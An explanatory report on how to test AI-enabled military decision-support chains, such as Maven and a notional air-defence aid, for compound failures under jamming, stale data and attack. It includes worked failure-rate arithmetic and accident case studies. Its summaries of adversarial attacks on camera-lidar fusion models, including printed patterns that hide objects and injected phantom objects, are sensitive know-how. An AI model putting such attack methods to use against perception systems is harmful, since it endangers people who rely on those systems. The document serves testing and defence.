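# Testing AI-enabled military decision systems for compound failures under degraded communications and attack

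## What these systems do and what counts as a compound failure

A military decision-support system is software that processes data and offers a commander or operator a picture of the situation, a ranking or a course of action. A person still makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees; much of it now learns patterns from data instead. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to cases in which a human uses an AI system to decide something, and excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last part of its flight.

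Newer systems link several AI components in a chain. One detects objects in images, another merges reports from many sensors, and another proposes what to do. Each can pass its own test while the whole chain fails, and the danger grows when an enemy jams radios, cuts links and sends decoys at the same time. A compound failure is a harmful outcome that two or more faults or stresses produce together and that testing each alone would not predict. The term is a working label, and no established standard covers testing for such failures, so testers have to assemble the practice from military test policy, safety engineering, statistics and the newer field of AI evaluation.

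### From sensor to action

The US Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* divides command and control, the directing of forces, into the functions "sense", "make sense" and "act". Testers need a finer division. A sensor collects raw data. The perception stage turns that data into detections and classifications, such as "armoured vehicle, 85 per cent confidence". Fusion combines reports from several sensors or units into one set of tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and where it is heading, and attaches an identity to each track. The recommendation stage proposes or ranks actions based on those identified tracks. An operator then accepts, rejects or questions the proposal before anyone acts.

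The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is a working chain of this kind. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes it in detail. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images and drone video and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. A single map shows these detections alongside other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the strike.

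Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add another layer by using other models' output as their input. A former chief technology officer of Maven, whose account CSIS relays, said the language models take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns across time. In one Palantir demonstration, a language-model agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

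Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has called the aim a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. This was slow, but it meant that a person looked at the data at each transfer. Removing the transfers also removes those checks, unless the system's designers add others.

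### The scale of present use

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets.

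The number of users has risen just as steeply. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

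These figures measure activity, not how often the chain was right, and there is little public evidence of its accuracy. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in the war, and the Pentagon gave no specific examples of what the usage had produced, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The claims about speed also need care. Stanley's statement describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" and, a page later, the time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region falling from weeks to hours, though both claims may be true if they refer to different steps.

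Accounts also differ on what the language models did. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude, Anthropic's model, was mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that humans still drove targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters to testers because a summary that omits a caveat and a target list with a wrong entry need different tests. Stanley said in a sworn court statement that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, also played a part in the campaign, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

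One strike on the first day hit a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and killed at least 175 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. The reporting does not establish whether any part of Maven contributed. Still, a tester would want to trace how old data entering at the start of a fast chain affects each step through to the end.

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further with Agent Network, which uses agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and tools. According to the Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and it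 promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far that promise has been met. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had made no statement about their status. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. The office responsible for both programmes has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and outside experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about it, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

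### A notional air-defence aid

Maven is too large, and too much of it is secret, to serve as a worked example. A small invented system does better. Suppose that an air-defence unit guards an airfield with the help of a decision aid made up of these parts:

- a radar, which measures the position, height and speed of aircraft every few seconds;
- a camera with a vision model, which classifies what is in the image and attaches a confidence score;
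- an identification friend or foe (IFF) set, which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically;
- a data link, over which neighbouring units pass their own tracks and identities;
- a fusion engine, which merges all of this into one list of tracks marked friend, hostile or unknown;
- a language-model recommender, which takes the track list and the unit's rules for opening fire and drafts ranked options with a short reason for each;
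- one watch officer, who alone can order the unit to fire.

The recommender has a rough real-world precedent. In 2025 the US Air Force held an event to design AI services that help operators "match effectors", or pair weapons with targets, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*.

For example, suppose a friendly jet is returning home, low and fast. The radar locates it 40 kilometres away, and the vision model labels its shape "fighter aircraft". The IFF set queries it and receives a valid reply. A neighbouring unit that has followed the jet for ten minutes sends its track and identity over the link. The fusion engine matches the four reports to a single object and marks it as a friend. The recommender ranks "no action, continue tracking" first, and the officer agrees at a glance.

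A valid IFF reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little, because neither an enemy nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer.

### Degraded communications and adversarial conditions

Degraded communications are links that are down, intermittent, slow or short of bandwidth. The military abbreviation is DDIL, which Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, spells out as denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, who work for the US Army and Britain's defence science laboratory, list environmental and systemic causes as well as adversarial ones, so the term also covers links blocked by a ridge or slowed by an overloaded network. If the link to a neighbouring unit drops for 90 seconds, a friendly jet flying at 250 metres a second travels 22.5 kilometres while the officer's screen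 still shows its last reported position.

Adversarial conditions are deliberate enemy actions against the system: jamming, which drowns a signal in noise; spoofing, which imitates a real signal; decoys; cyberattacks; and manipulated data. For example, an enemy might fly a cheap drone with a reflector that returns as strong a radar echo as a fighter. The radar would work properly and measure the echo correctly, but the system's picture of the airspace would still be wrong.

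Degraded communications and attack overlap, since jamming is an attack that causes lost links. Both can also occur without radio interference. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. Military software that depended on such a site could lose its computing power and stored data at the same time.

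Daniels advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is installing Maven-linked equipment with forward units, where links are most exposed. Daniels also suggests, plausibly, that decision aids could help troops piece together a fragmented picture of the situation. But officers most want that help when the aid's inputs are worst, so a test with every link working leaves out much of the use that matters.

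### Four ways for things to go wrong

The simplest failure is a single fault. For example, if ice covers the camera lens, the vision model returns nothing useful, but the radar, the IFF set and the data link can still identify a jet.

A cascade starts with one fault that causes the next. Suppose the vision model labels the returning jet a cruise missile with high confidence. The fusion engine gives that label more weight than the IFF reply and marks the track hostile, so the recommender ranks interception first. Only the vision model malfunctioned, and the other stages processed a bad input as designed. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element that causes another element to fail (reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*).

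In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts directly, instead of one through another. If the aid's IFF set and data link share a radio band, a single jammer in that band jams both, and the officer loses two ways of recognising a friend that had seemed independent. The safety-engineering firm exida explains that the standard groups such cases under "dependent" failures, whose joint probability is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. A supplier can also be a common cause. When the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude during a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Maven's language tools all depended on Anthropic's models. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying, "We were single-threaded on one vendor."

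In an interaction, the system tolerates each of two stresses separately but not both together, and this can happen without any component failing. Suppose the aid's specification allows the data link to run 30 seconds late, because IFF will identify friends in the meantime. It also allows the occasional missed IFF reply, because the link will supply the identity. The aid passes a test with a late link and working IFF, and another with a missed reply and a prompt link. Later, in operation, a busy network delays the link while a returning jet banks so that its wing blocks its antenna. The jet is 7.5 kilometres from its last reported position and gives no IFF reply. The fusion engine cannot match it to the old track, so it opens a new one for an unknown aircraft heading for the airfield at speed.

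Compound failures include cascades, common-cause failures and interactions, but not a single fault contained by its own component or a backup. Cascades are the borderline case because one fault is enough to start them. Testers will catch many cascades by breaking one part and running the whole chain, but not by testing each part separately. Interactions are harder to find because breaking parts one at a time can miss them completely, even when the whole chain is running. Real events will often mix these kinds of failure, as when a jammer (a common cause) weakens two sources, either of which would otherwise have stopped a cascade.

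### What testers mean by testing

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation assesses that data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

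Military testers also distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building the system, often in one component at a time. Operational testing puts the system in front of real users in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for use. For the notional aid, developmental testing would include measuring how often the vision model confuses a jet with a missile. Operational testing would put a watch officer at the console at night with a patchy link and several aircraft inbound. Both can miss a compound failure if the engineers never run the whole chain under stress and the operational trial is too short to reach the combination of conditions that triggers it.

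Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that evidence about components is a weak guide to how an assembly of agents will behave. Some behaviour appears only in the assembly and is hard to trace to any one part, and outputs that are valid separately can conflict when combined. Their review covers agents that choose their own sources and tools, so the warning applies most directly to systems like Agent Network. The notional aid is much easier to test because the connections between its parts are fixed, but testing still did not catch the late link or the missed reply.

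## How failures in perception, fusion and recommendation combine

A decision aid's designers usually count on one stage to catch another's mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on whether the stages fail at the same time. This section uses made-up, round failure rates for the notional air-defence aid to show how large the effect can be, but the mechanisms are real and researchers have measured several.

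### Common causes

Suppose the aid has three safeguards against firing on a friendly jet: the IFF reply, the identity that a neighbouring unit sends over the data link, and a radio call from the watch officer to the pilot. Each fails in 5 per cent of encounters. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing in the same encounter would be

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is 0.0125 per cent, or one encounter in 8,000.

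However, all three safeguards use radio. Suppose an enemy jams the airfield's radios in 10 per cent of encounters, and jamming raises each safeguard's failure rate to 40 per cent. For the average to stay at 5 per cent, the rate without jamming must be about 1.1 per cent. All three safeguards then fail together in 6.4 per cent of jammed encounters (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and in roughly one in 730,000 of the others. Over all encounters, the joint failure rate is

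0.1 × 0.064 + 0.9 × 0.0000014 ≈ 0.0064

That is 0.64 per cent, or about one encounter in 156, which is some 50 times the figure that independence predicts.

The safeguards' individual test records would not reveal this, because each safeguard still fails 5 per cent of the time. Testing the whole chain on days without jamming would also miss it, since almost all the joint failures happen under jamming. The calculation is also fairly favourable to the aid, because it assumes that the three safeguards fail independently once jamming has begun. If a jammer strong enough to block one of them always blocks the other two, jamming alone causes a joint failure in 4 per cent of all encounters.

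AI components can fail for the same reason even without enemy action, for instance if their training data was similar. This weakens the case for the common idea of using one model to check another. The clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models answering forecasting questions, so they are only indirect evidence about military systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 such questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

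Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The ten agents, trading in a simulated prediction market, were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so using ten agents did not improve accuracy.

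A high correlation does not prove that two models share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unconnected models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. If haze makes two vision models fail at once, the aid loses both whatever the reason, but the reason affects which remedy would work. Training one of them on different data would help only if the models share a blind spot. It would not help if the hazy image contains too little information for any model.

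It also matters whether the models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If one vision model labels a friendly jet a missile and another labels it a helicopter, the conflict may alert the officer, but if both label it a missile, the second label looks like confirmation of the first.

### Double counting

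A fusion engine can also create false confirmation by counting one piece of evidence more than once. Suppose 10 per cent of the aircraft approaching the airfield are hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. A forward unit reports that one of them is hostile. Such a report is nine times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one, so its likelihood ratio is nine. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile.

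Now suppose two other units each relay the report, so the aid receives two copies. There is still only one observation, so the right answer is still 50 per cent. If the fusion engine treats the copies as independent, it multiplies the odds by nine twice, giving 81 to 9, or 90 per cent. A third copy would raise it to almost 99 per cent.

Sensor network engineers call double counting of the same source "data incest." *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) traces it to two separate paths from one source to the same receiver. Designers of military networks often create such paths so that a message can get through when a link fails, but this redundancy can make double counting more likely.

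The receiver can correct the error if it can identify the evidence the copies share. Suppose both relaying units also detect the aircraft, and each adds weak evidence of its own with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each then sends the aid a combined ratio of 18. Multiplying the two combined ratios gives 324 and a 97 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Dividing by the forward unit's original 9, which the engine has counted twice, gives the correct ratio of 36 and a chance of 80 per cent.

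But that correction requires the original figure. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a small network in which the last node can remove the duplicate exactly, then shows that this becomes impossible once the link that carried the original estimate to that node is deleted. In the aid's case, jamming the link to the forward unit would leave the engine with two messages of 18 and no way to work out how much information they share. A list of original sources attached to each message would at least show that they overlap.

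A language-model recommender could also double-count a sighting that appears in several places in its input. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares remedies, including removing duplicates and discounting overlapping reports, against the mathematically exact answer. It also cites earlier work in which the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. If that holds for recommenders, testers would need to repeat a double-counting test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

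### Covariance intersection

Double counting affects positions as well as identities. Suppose two tracks place a jet at slightly different points, each with a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the tracks reduces the typical error to 71 metres. If both tracks came from the same radar, the error is still 100 metres, and an engine that reports 71 metres understates it.

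Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates when nobody knows how much they share. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits it to Julier and Uhlmann. For two position estimates x₁ and x₂, the combined estimate x and its uncertainty P are

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are covariance matrices, which describe the size of the likely error in each direction, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information an estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds the two amounts in full, whereas covariance intersection first multiplies them by ω and 1 − ω. Because these weights add up to one, any information the estimates have in common is counted only once.

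The designer still has to choose ω. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which applies the method to drones that exchange tracks, uses the value that minimizes the combined region of uncertainty. According to *State Estimation* (2026), any value from 0 to 1 gives a consistent result, meaning one that does not understate the error. That guarantee depends on the inputs, so if a radar's reported error is too small, covariance intersection will pass the mistake on.

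Covariance intersection can give a less precise estimate than ordinary fusion. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates along a single line, each with a variance (the square of the typical error) of 1. Ordinary fusion reduces the variance to one half, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. For the jet, the typical error stays at 100 metres. If the two tracks really were independent, that error is larger than necessary, and the search area is twice the size it needs to be.

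Covariance intersection works better when the two estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar is accurate to 100 metres north–south and 200 metres east–west, and the reverse is true of another. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of about 126 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give about 89 metres if the radars' errors were independent.

Designers can treat identity reports in a similar way. If the engine gives each of two reports half its weight, it multiplies the odds by the square root of 9 for each report, or by 9 in total, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile stays at 50 per cent. This is correct if the two are copies of one report, but if they are independent the chance should be 90 per cent, and the aid would be slow to recognise a real attack. An air-defence unit may not have time for that delay, so recording where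 each report came from is better than treating them all as possible copies.

Testers can check a fusion engine for overconfidence by comparing its actual errors with the errors it reports, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends. On a test range, where the aircraft's true position is known, the squared error divided by the reported variance should average about 1 in each direction. An engine that reports a typical error of 71 metres when the actual figure is 100 would score about 2. A persistent mismatch indicates a hidden correlation, a timing error or a wrong assumption about sensor noise, though it does not show which.

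### Stale data and swapped identities

Suppose a neighbouring unit's report on a friendly jet arrives 8 seconds late. At 250 metres a second, the jet has flown 2 kilometres in that time. If an unidentified aircraft is following 2 kilometres behind, the reported position now matches the follower's. Fusion engines match reports to tracks largely by distance, so the engine labels the follower a friend and leaves the real friend without an identity. The delay endangers the friendly jet and could protect an enemy.

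An accurate timestamp prevents much of this, because the engine can move the old position forward along the jet's course. The correction is less reliable when the jet turns. At a turn rate of 3 degrees a second, the jet is about 400 metres from its predicted position after 8 seconds. The engine can accept matches within a wider radius, but then more aircraft fall inside it. If a relay replaces the time of measurement with the time of forwarding, the engine cannot detect the delay between the two or correct for it.

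The best public measurements of how stale data affects fusion systems come from self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed the camera stream, the lidar stream or both in recorded driving data. With both streams on time, a fusion model called BEVFusion scored 88.8 out of 100 for detecting cars. A one-frame camera delay reduced the score by 7.4 per cent, and a one-frame lidar delay reduced it by 65.5 per cent. Delaying both reduced it by 89.2 per cent, to 9.6. If the two separate losses had simply compounded, the score would have fallen by about 68 per cent, to 28.

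This measured interaction did not appear in every model. A second detector, MVXNet, dropped from 84.1 to 9.7 with a one-frame lidar delay, but delaying the camera made almost no difference, whether or not the lidar was also delayed. Testers therefore cannot assume that a pair of delays that is dangerous in one design will be dangerous in another.

A third model tracks cars from frame to frame. Delaying both streams by the same five frames reduced its tracking accuracy by only 1.4 per cent, but random delays that differed between the streams reduced it by 60.5 per cent. Two equally late streams still match each other. If every source in the air-defence aid ran 8 seconds late, the officer would see a consistent picture in which a fast jet was 2 kilometres from its true position, and comparing the sources would not reveal the error.

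Shahriar and colleagues also fed old lidar data to a complete driving system in simulation. In one run the car hit an oncoming truck that it had failed to detect, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test this on a real car. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's internal network, but ordinary network congestion can also delay data in a less targeted way.

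Performance under mild delays may not predict performance under severe ones. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that accuracy fell linearly as the share of frozen frames rose from 10 to 90 per cent, and used this to justify testing only at 50 per cent. But in *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that their fusion detectors held up when the chance of a frozen frame was 20 or 40 per cent, then deteriorated sharply at 60 per cent. A tester who assumed a linear decline could miss such a drop.

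### Uncertainty lost between stages

Suppose haze obscures an approaching object, and the vision model gives a 60 per cent probability that it is a cruise missile and 40 per cent that it is a fighter. For simplicity, assume that all nearby fighters are friendly and that the model has no built-in bias towards either class. The image is then weak evidence of a threat, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the prior probability that the object is hostile is 10 per cent, the fusion engine should raise it to about 14 per cent.

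But the message format between the two stages has a field for the label and none for the confidence score, so the engine receives only "missile". Its designers set the weight of that label from tests in clear weather, where it had a likelihood ratio of 9, so the engine calculates a probability of 50 per cent. The vision model reported low confidence and the engine applied its rule correctly, but the interface between them dropped the confidence score and caused the error.

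Now add double counting. The aid sends its label to the neighbouring unit, which sends it back over the data link as if it were a new report. The chance that the aircraft is hostile, as the engine calculates it, depends on both faults:

| | Confidence score kept | Confidence score dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Report counted once | 14% | 50% |
| Report counted twice | 20% | 90% |

If the aid marks tracks as hostile above 80 per cent, it takes both faults to produce the wrong identity. The recommender then receives a track marked "hostile", with no trace of the 60 per cent score or the returning report, and ranks interception first. It may give a fluent, well-argued reason for that ranking. An officer affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may not ask where the label came from.

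In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose questions that help engineers find such faults while a system is still being designed. They ask how the system handles inputs with different levels of confidence, how much its output changes after a small change in input, and whether repeating an input strengthens its effect. They warn that a system that ignores uncertainty will struggle when a doubtful input contradicts a very certain one. In the aid, for example, a hazy image could contradict a valid IFF reply.

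Hard thresholds cause a related problem. If the aid changes a label at 50 per cent, a move from 49 to 51 can reverse the recommendation, and a move back can reverse it again. Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for removing a label than for applying it. For example, a track might be labelled hostile at 80 per cent and lose that label only below 60. This would steady the display, but it would also make a wrong label harder to remove. Their own worked example is an imagined air-traffic aid, so it does not show how often these faults occur.

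Unstable labels contributed to a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reconstruct the failure from the official investigation in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of earlier movement, so it never had enough history to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

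### Missing cross-checks

The neighbouring unit's track is most useful to the aid when it contradicts another input. If the vision model labels a friendly jet a missile, but the neighbour has been following that jet for ten minutes, the conflict gives the officer a reason to wait. When the link is down, the conflict doesn't appear, and unless the display clearly marks the outage, the officer sees the same screen as when the neighbour's track matches the label.

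The danger grows if errors and outages tend to happen together. Suppose the vision model mislabels 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, the link is down 10 per cent of the time, and a working link exposes 95 per cent of the errors. If errors and outages coincide only by chance, the share of friendly aircraft with an unexposed wrong label is

0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.0029

or 0.29 per cent. But an attack may bring smoke and decoys, which confuse the camera, along with jamming, which cuts the link. If half the errors happen during outages, the share becomes

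0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0105

or 1.05 per cent. That is more than three times as high, although the vision model is no less accurate overall and the link is down no more often.

One defence is to give each source a trust score. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) scores sources and tracks by whether their information fits the laws of physics and the reports of trusted sources. It also separates "distrusted" from "untrusted", which means neither trusted nor distrusted. The aid's display needs to distinguish similarly between a neighbour that disagrees and one that has stopped reporting. Trust scores are only a partial defence, because fewer working links leave fewer sources to compare.

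### Faults and attacks on fused sensors

Experiments with self-driving cars have also tested sensors that lose data or are manipulated by an attacker. Liu and colleagues tested six camera–lidar detectors against 16 types of corruption, including pairs of faults. Losing some camera views or receiving incomplete lidar returns had little effect on its own. Performance fell substantially when both happened at once, which testing each fault alone would not have revealed.

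Good performance on clean data did not guarantee robustness. The detector with the best clean score, 74.0, kept about 62 per cent of its performance on average across the corruptions, while another with a clean score of 72.9 kept about 67 per cent. In a separate benchmark of ten types of degradation, described in *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), robustness also depended strongly on how the model combined data from its sensors.

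An attack on one sensor can mislead a fusion model even when the other sensor is undisturbed. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered only the camera inputs to six camera–lidar models. When they placed a printed pattern on a target object, the models' average detection score for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects barely changed. The lidar data still showed the target, but all six models weighted the misleading image heavily enough to reduce the target's score substantially.

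Another version of the attack put the pattern on the background, such as the road, to hide any object nearby. It seriously affected only two of the six models. One model's overall detection score fell from 0.824 to 0.353, while the scores of the four resistant models barely changed. Fusion design therefore mattered much more for this attack than for the other. Cheng and colleagues also photographed real pedestrians with a printed pattern and combined the photographs with existing lidar data. The average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, which suggests that the attack still works when the pattern is printed and photographed, although the test did not involve a moving car with live sensors.

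An attacker can also try to make the sensors agree on something false. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The perception model accepted the false objects in 342 scenes (85.5 per cent), and accepted false vehicles slightly more often than false pedestrians. Khan and Hasan edited the data directly rather than deceiving physical sensors, so the figure measures how often the model accepts false data once it is inserted, not how often an enemy could insert it. The figure also does not show how much the false camera image added to the effect of the false lidar data.

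Physical attacks on several sensors are possible in at least some conditions. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one study in which specially shaped objects fooled both camera and lidar, and another that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. But the evidence is thin. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, of which only seven examined fusion systems and only 15 included real-world tests. It also found that researchers who exposed a weakness in one sensor often recommended fusion without checking that it would stop the attack.

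### When fusion adds redundancy

There is still a good case for fusion. Zhang and colleagues argue that a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because an enemy would need detailed knowledge of the target system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise judges that attacks that need free access to an AI model are unlikely to work against well-protected military systems.

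These are fair objections to using the driving results to predict performance in war. But Zhang and colleagues studied concealment and left decoys for later work, and a decoy can affect several sensors at once. Their statement that adversarial attacks are limited to one type of sensor also conflicts with the multi-sensor attacks in the survey. The National Academies add that standard datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences trained against known attacks do not work well against new ones. Laboratory results for attacks and defences therefore do not establish how a fielded system will perform.

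The value of redundancy also changes with conditions. Suppose the aid takes a majority vote of three sources, each with the failure rates from the jamming example. If their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single source. With jamming as a common cause, the majority is wrong about 3.6 per cent of the time, so fusion still helps on average. During jamming, however, most of the benefit is lost, because the majority is wrong 35 per cent of the time and a single source 40 per cent. If jamming made each source wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong more often than a single source, about 65 per cent of the time.

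In the Uber crash, two of the three types of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to that model, whatever its current label. The system can then use earlier evidence when current evidence is poor. Accurate timing also becomes more important, because a late report could lead the system to attach the wrong history to an object.

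Fusion adds the most protection when its sources fail for different reasons, when the engine can work without one of them, and when it shows the operator where they conflict. The sources must also provide the same kind of information. If an enemy jams the IFF set and the data link, the aid's radar and camera can keep tracking a jet, but neither can reliably distinguish a friendly fighter from a hostile one of the same type. The aid therefore has redundancy for detecting aircraft but not for identifying them as friendly or hostile.

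## What past accidents show about combined failures

On 22 December 2024, equipment faults on the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea left its crew able to track friendly jets but not to identify them reliably, the same problem the notional aid has under jamming. The crew shot down an American F/A-18 fighter returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and nearly hit another. Both people aboard the downed jet ejected and survived.

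The US Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Accidents like this one give testers real combinations of conditions to work from, and the investigations often show which of those conditions the organisation already knew about.

### The USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that sail with it. Air Force Times gives the fullest public timeline, apparently in Zulu time (UTC), which is three hours behind local time. Other press accounts of the investigation fill in some of the events:

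- About 17:00 on 21 December: the group launches its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen.
- About 18:00 to just after 21:00: Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down.
- During the evening: the Houthis respond sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles. Commanders reassign some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprises the cruiser's captain.
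- As the jets return: a new watch takes over in the cruiser's combat information centre. A helicopter lands on the ship, so the crew has to reduce the coverage of the main radar. A radar aircraft overhead also has trouble with its own radar.
- 23:25: the cruiser fires at an F/A-18 that its crew has mistaken for a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us."
- 23:26: the cruiser fires at a second F/A-18.

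The crew fired the shots 92 seconds apart and was about to fire at a third jet when someone aboard shouted "abort", according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* listed several intermittent faults in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system: stale IFF data on the display, missing replies in the encrypted Mode 5, and a failure to match IFF data with a separate network that shares sensor data between ships and aircraft. Stale data can be more dangerous than a blank screen because an operator cannot tell whether an aircraft has not replied or its reply has not appeared.

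The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown aircraft heading for the carrier would very likely have been hostile. The ships had just spent several hours defending against missiles and drones (Fabey, *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*), so the crew had good reason to expect another attack.

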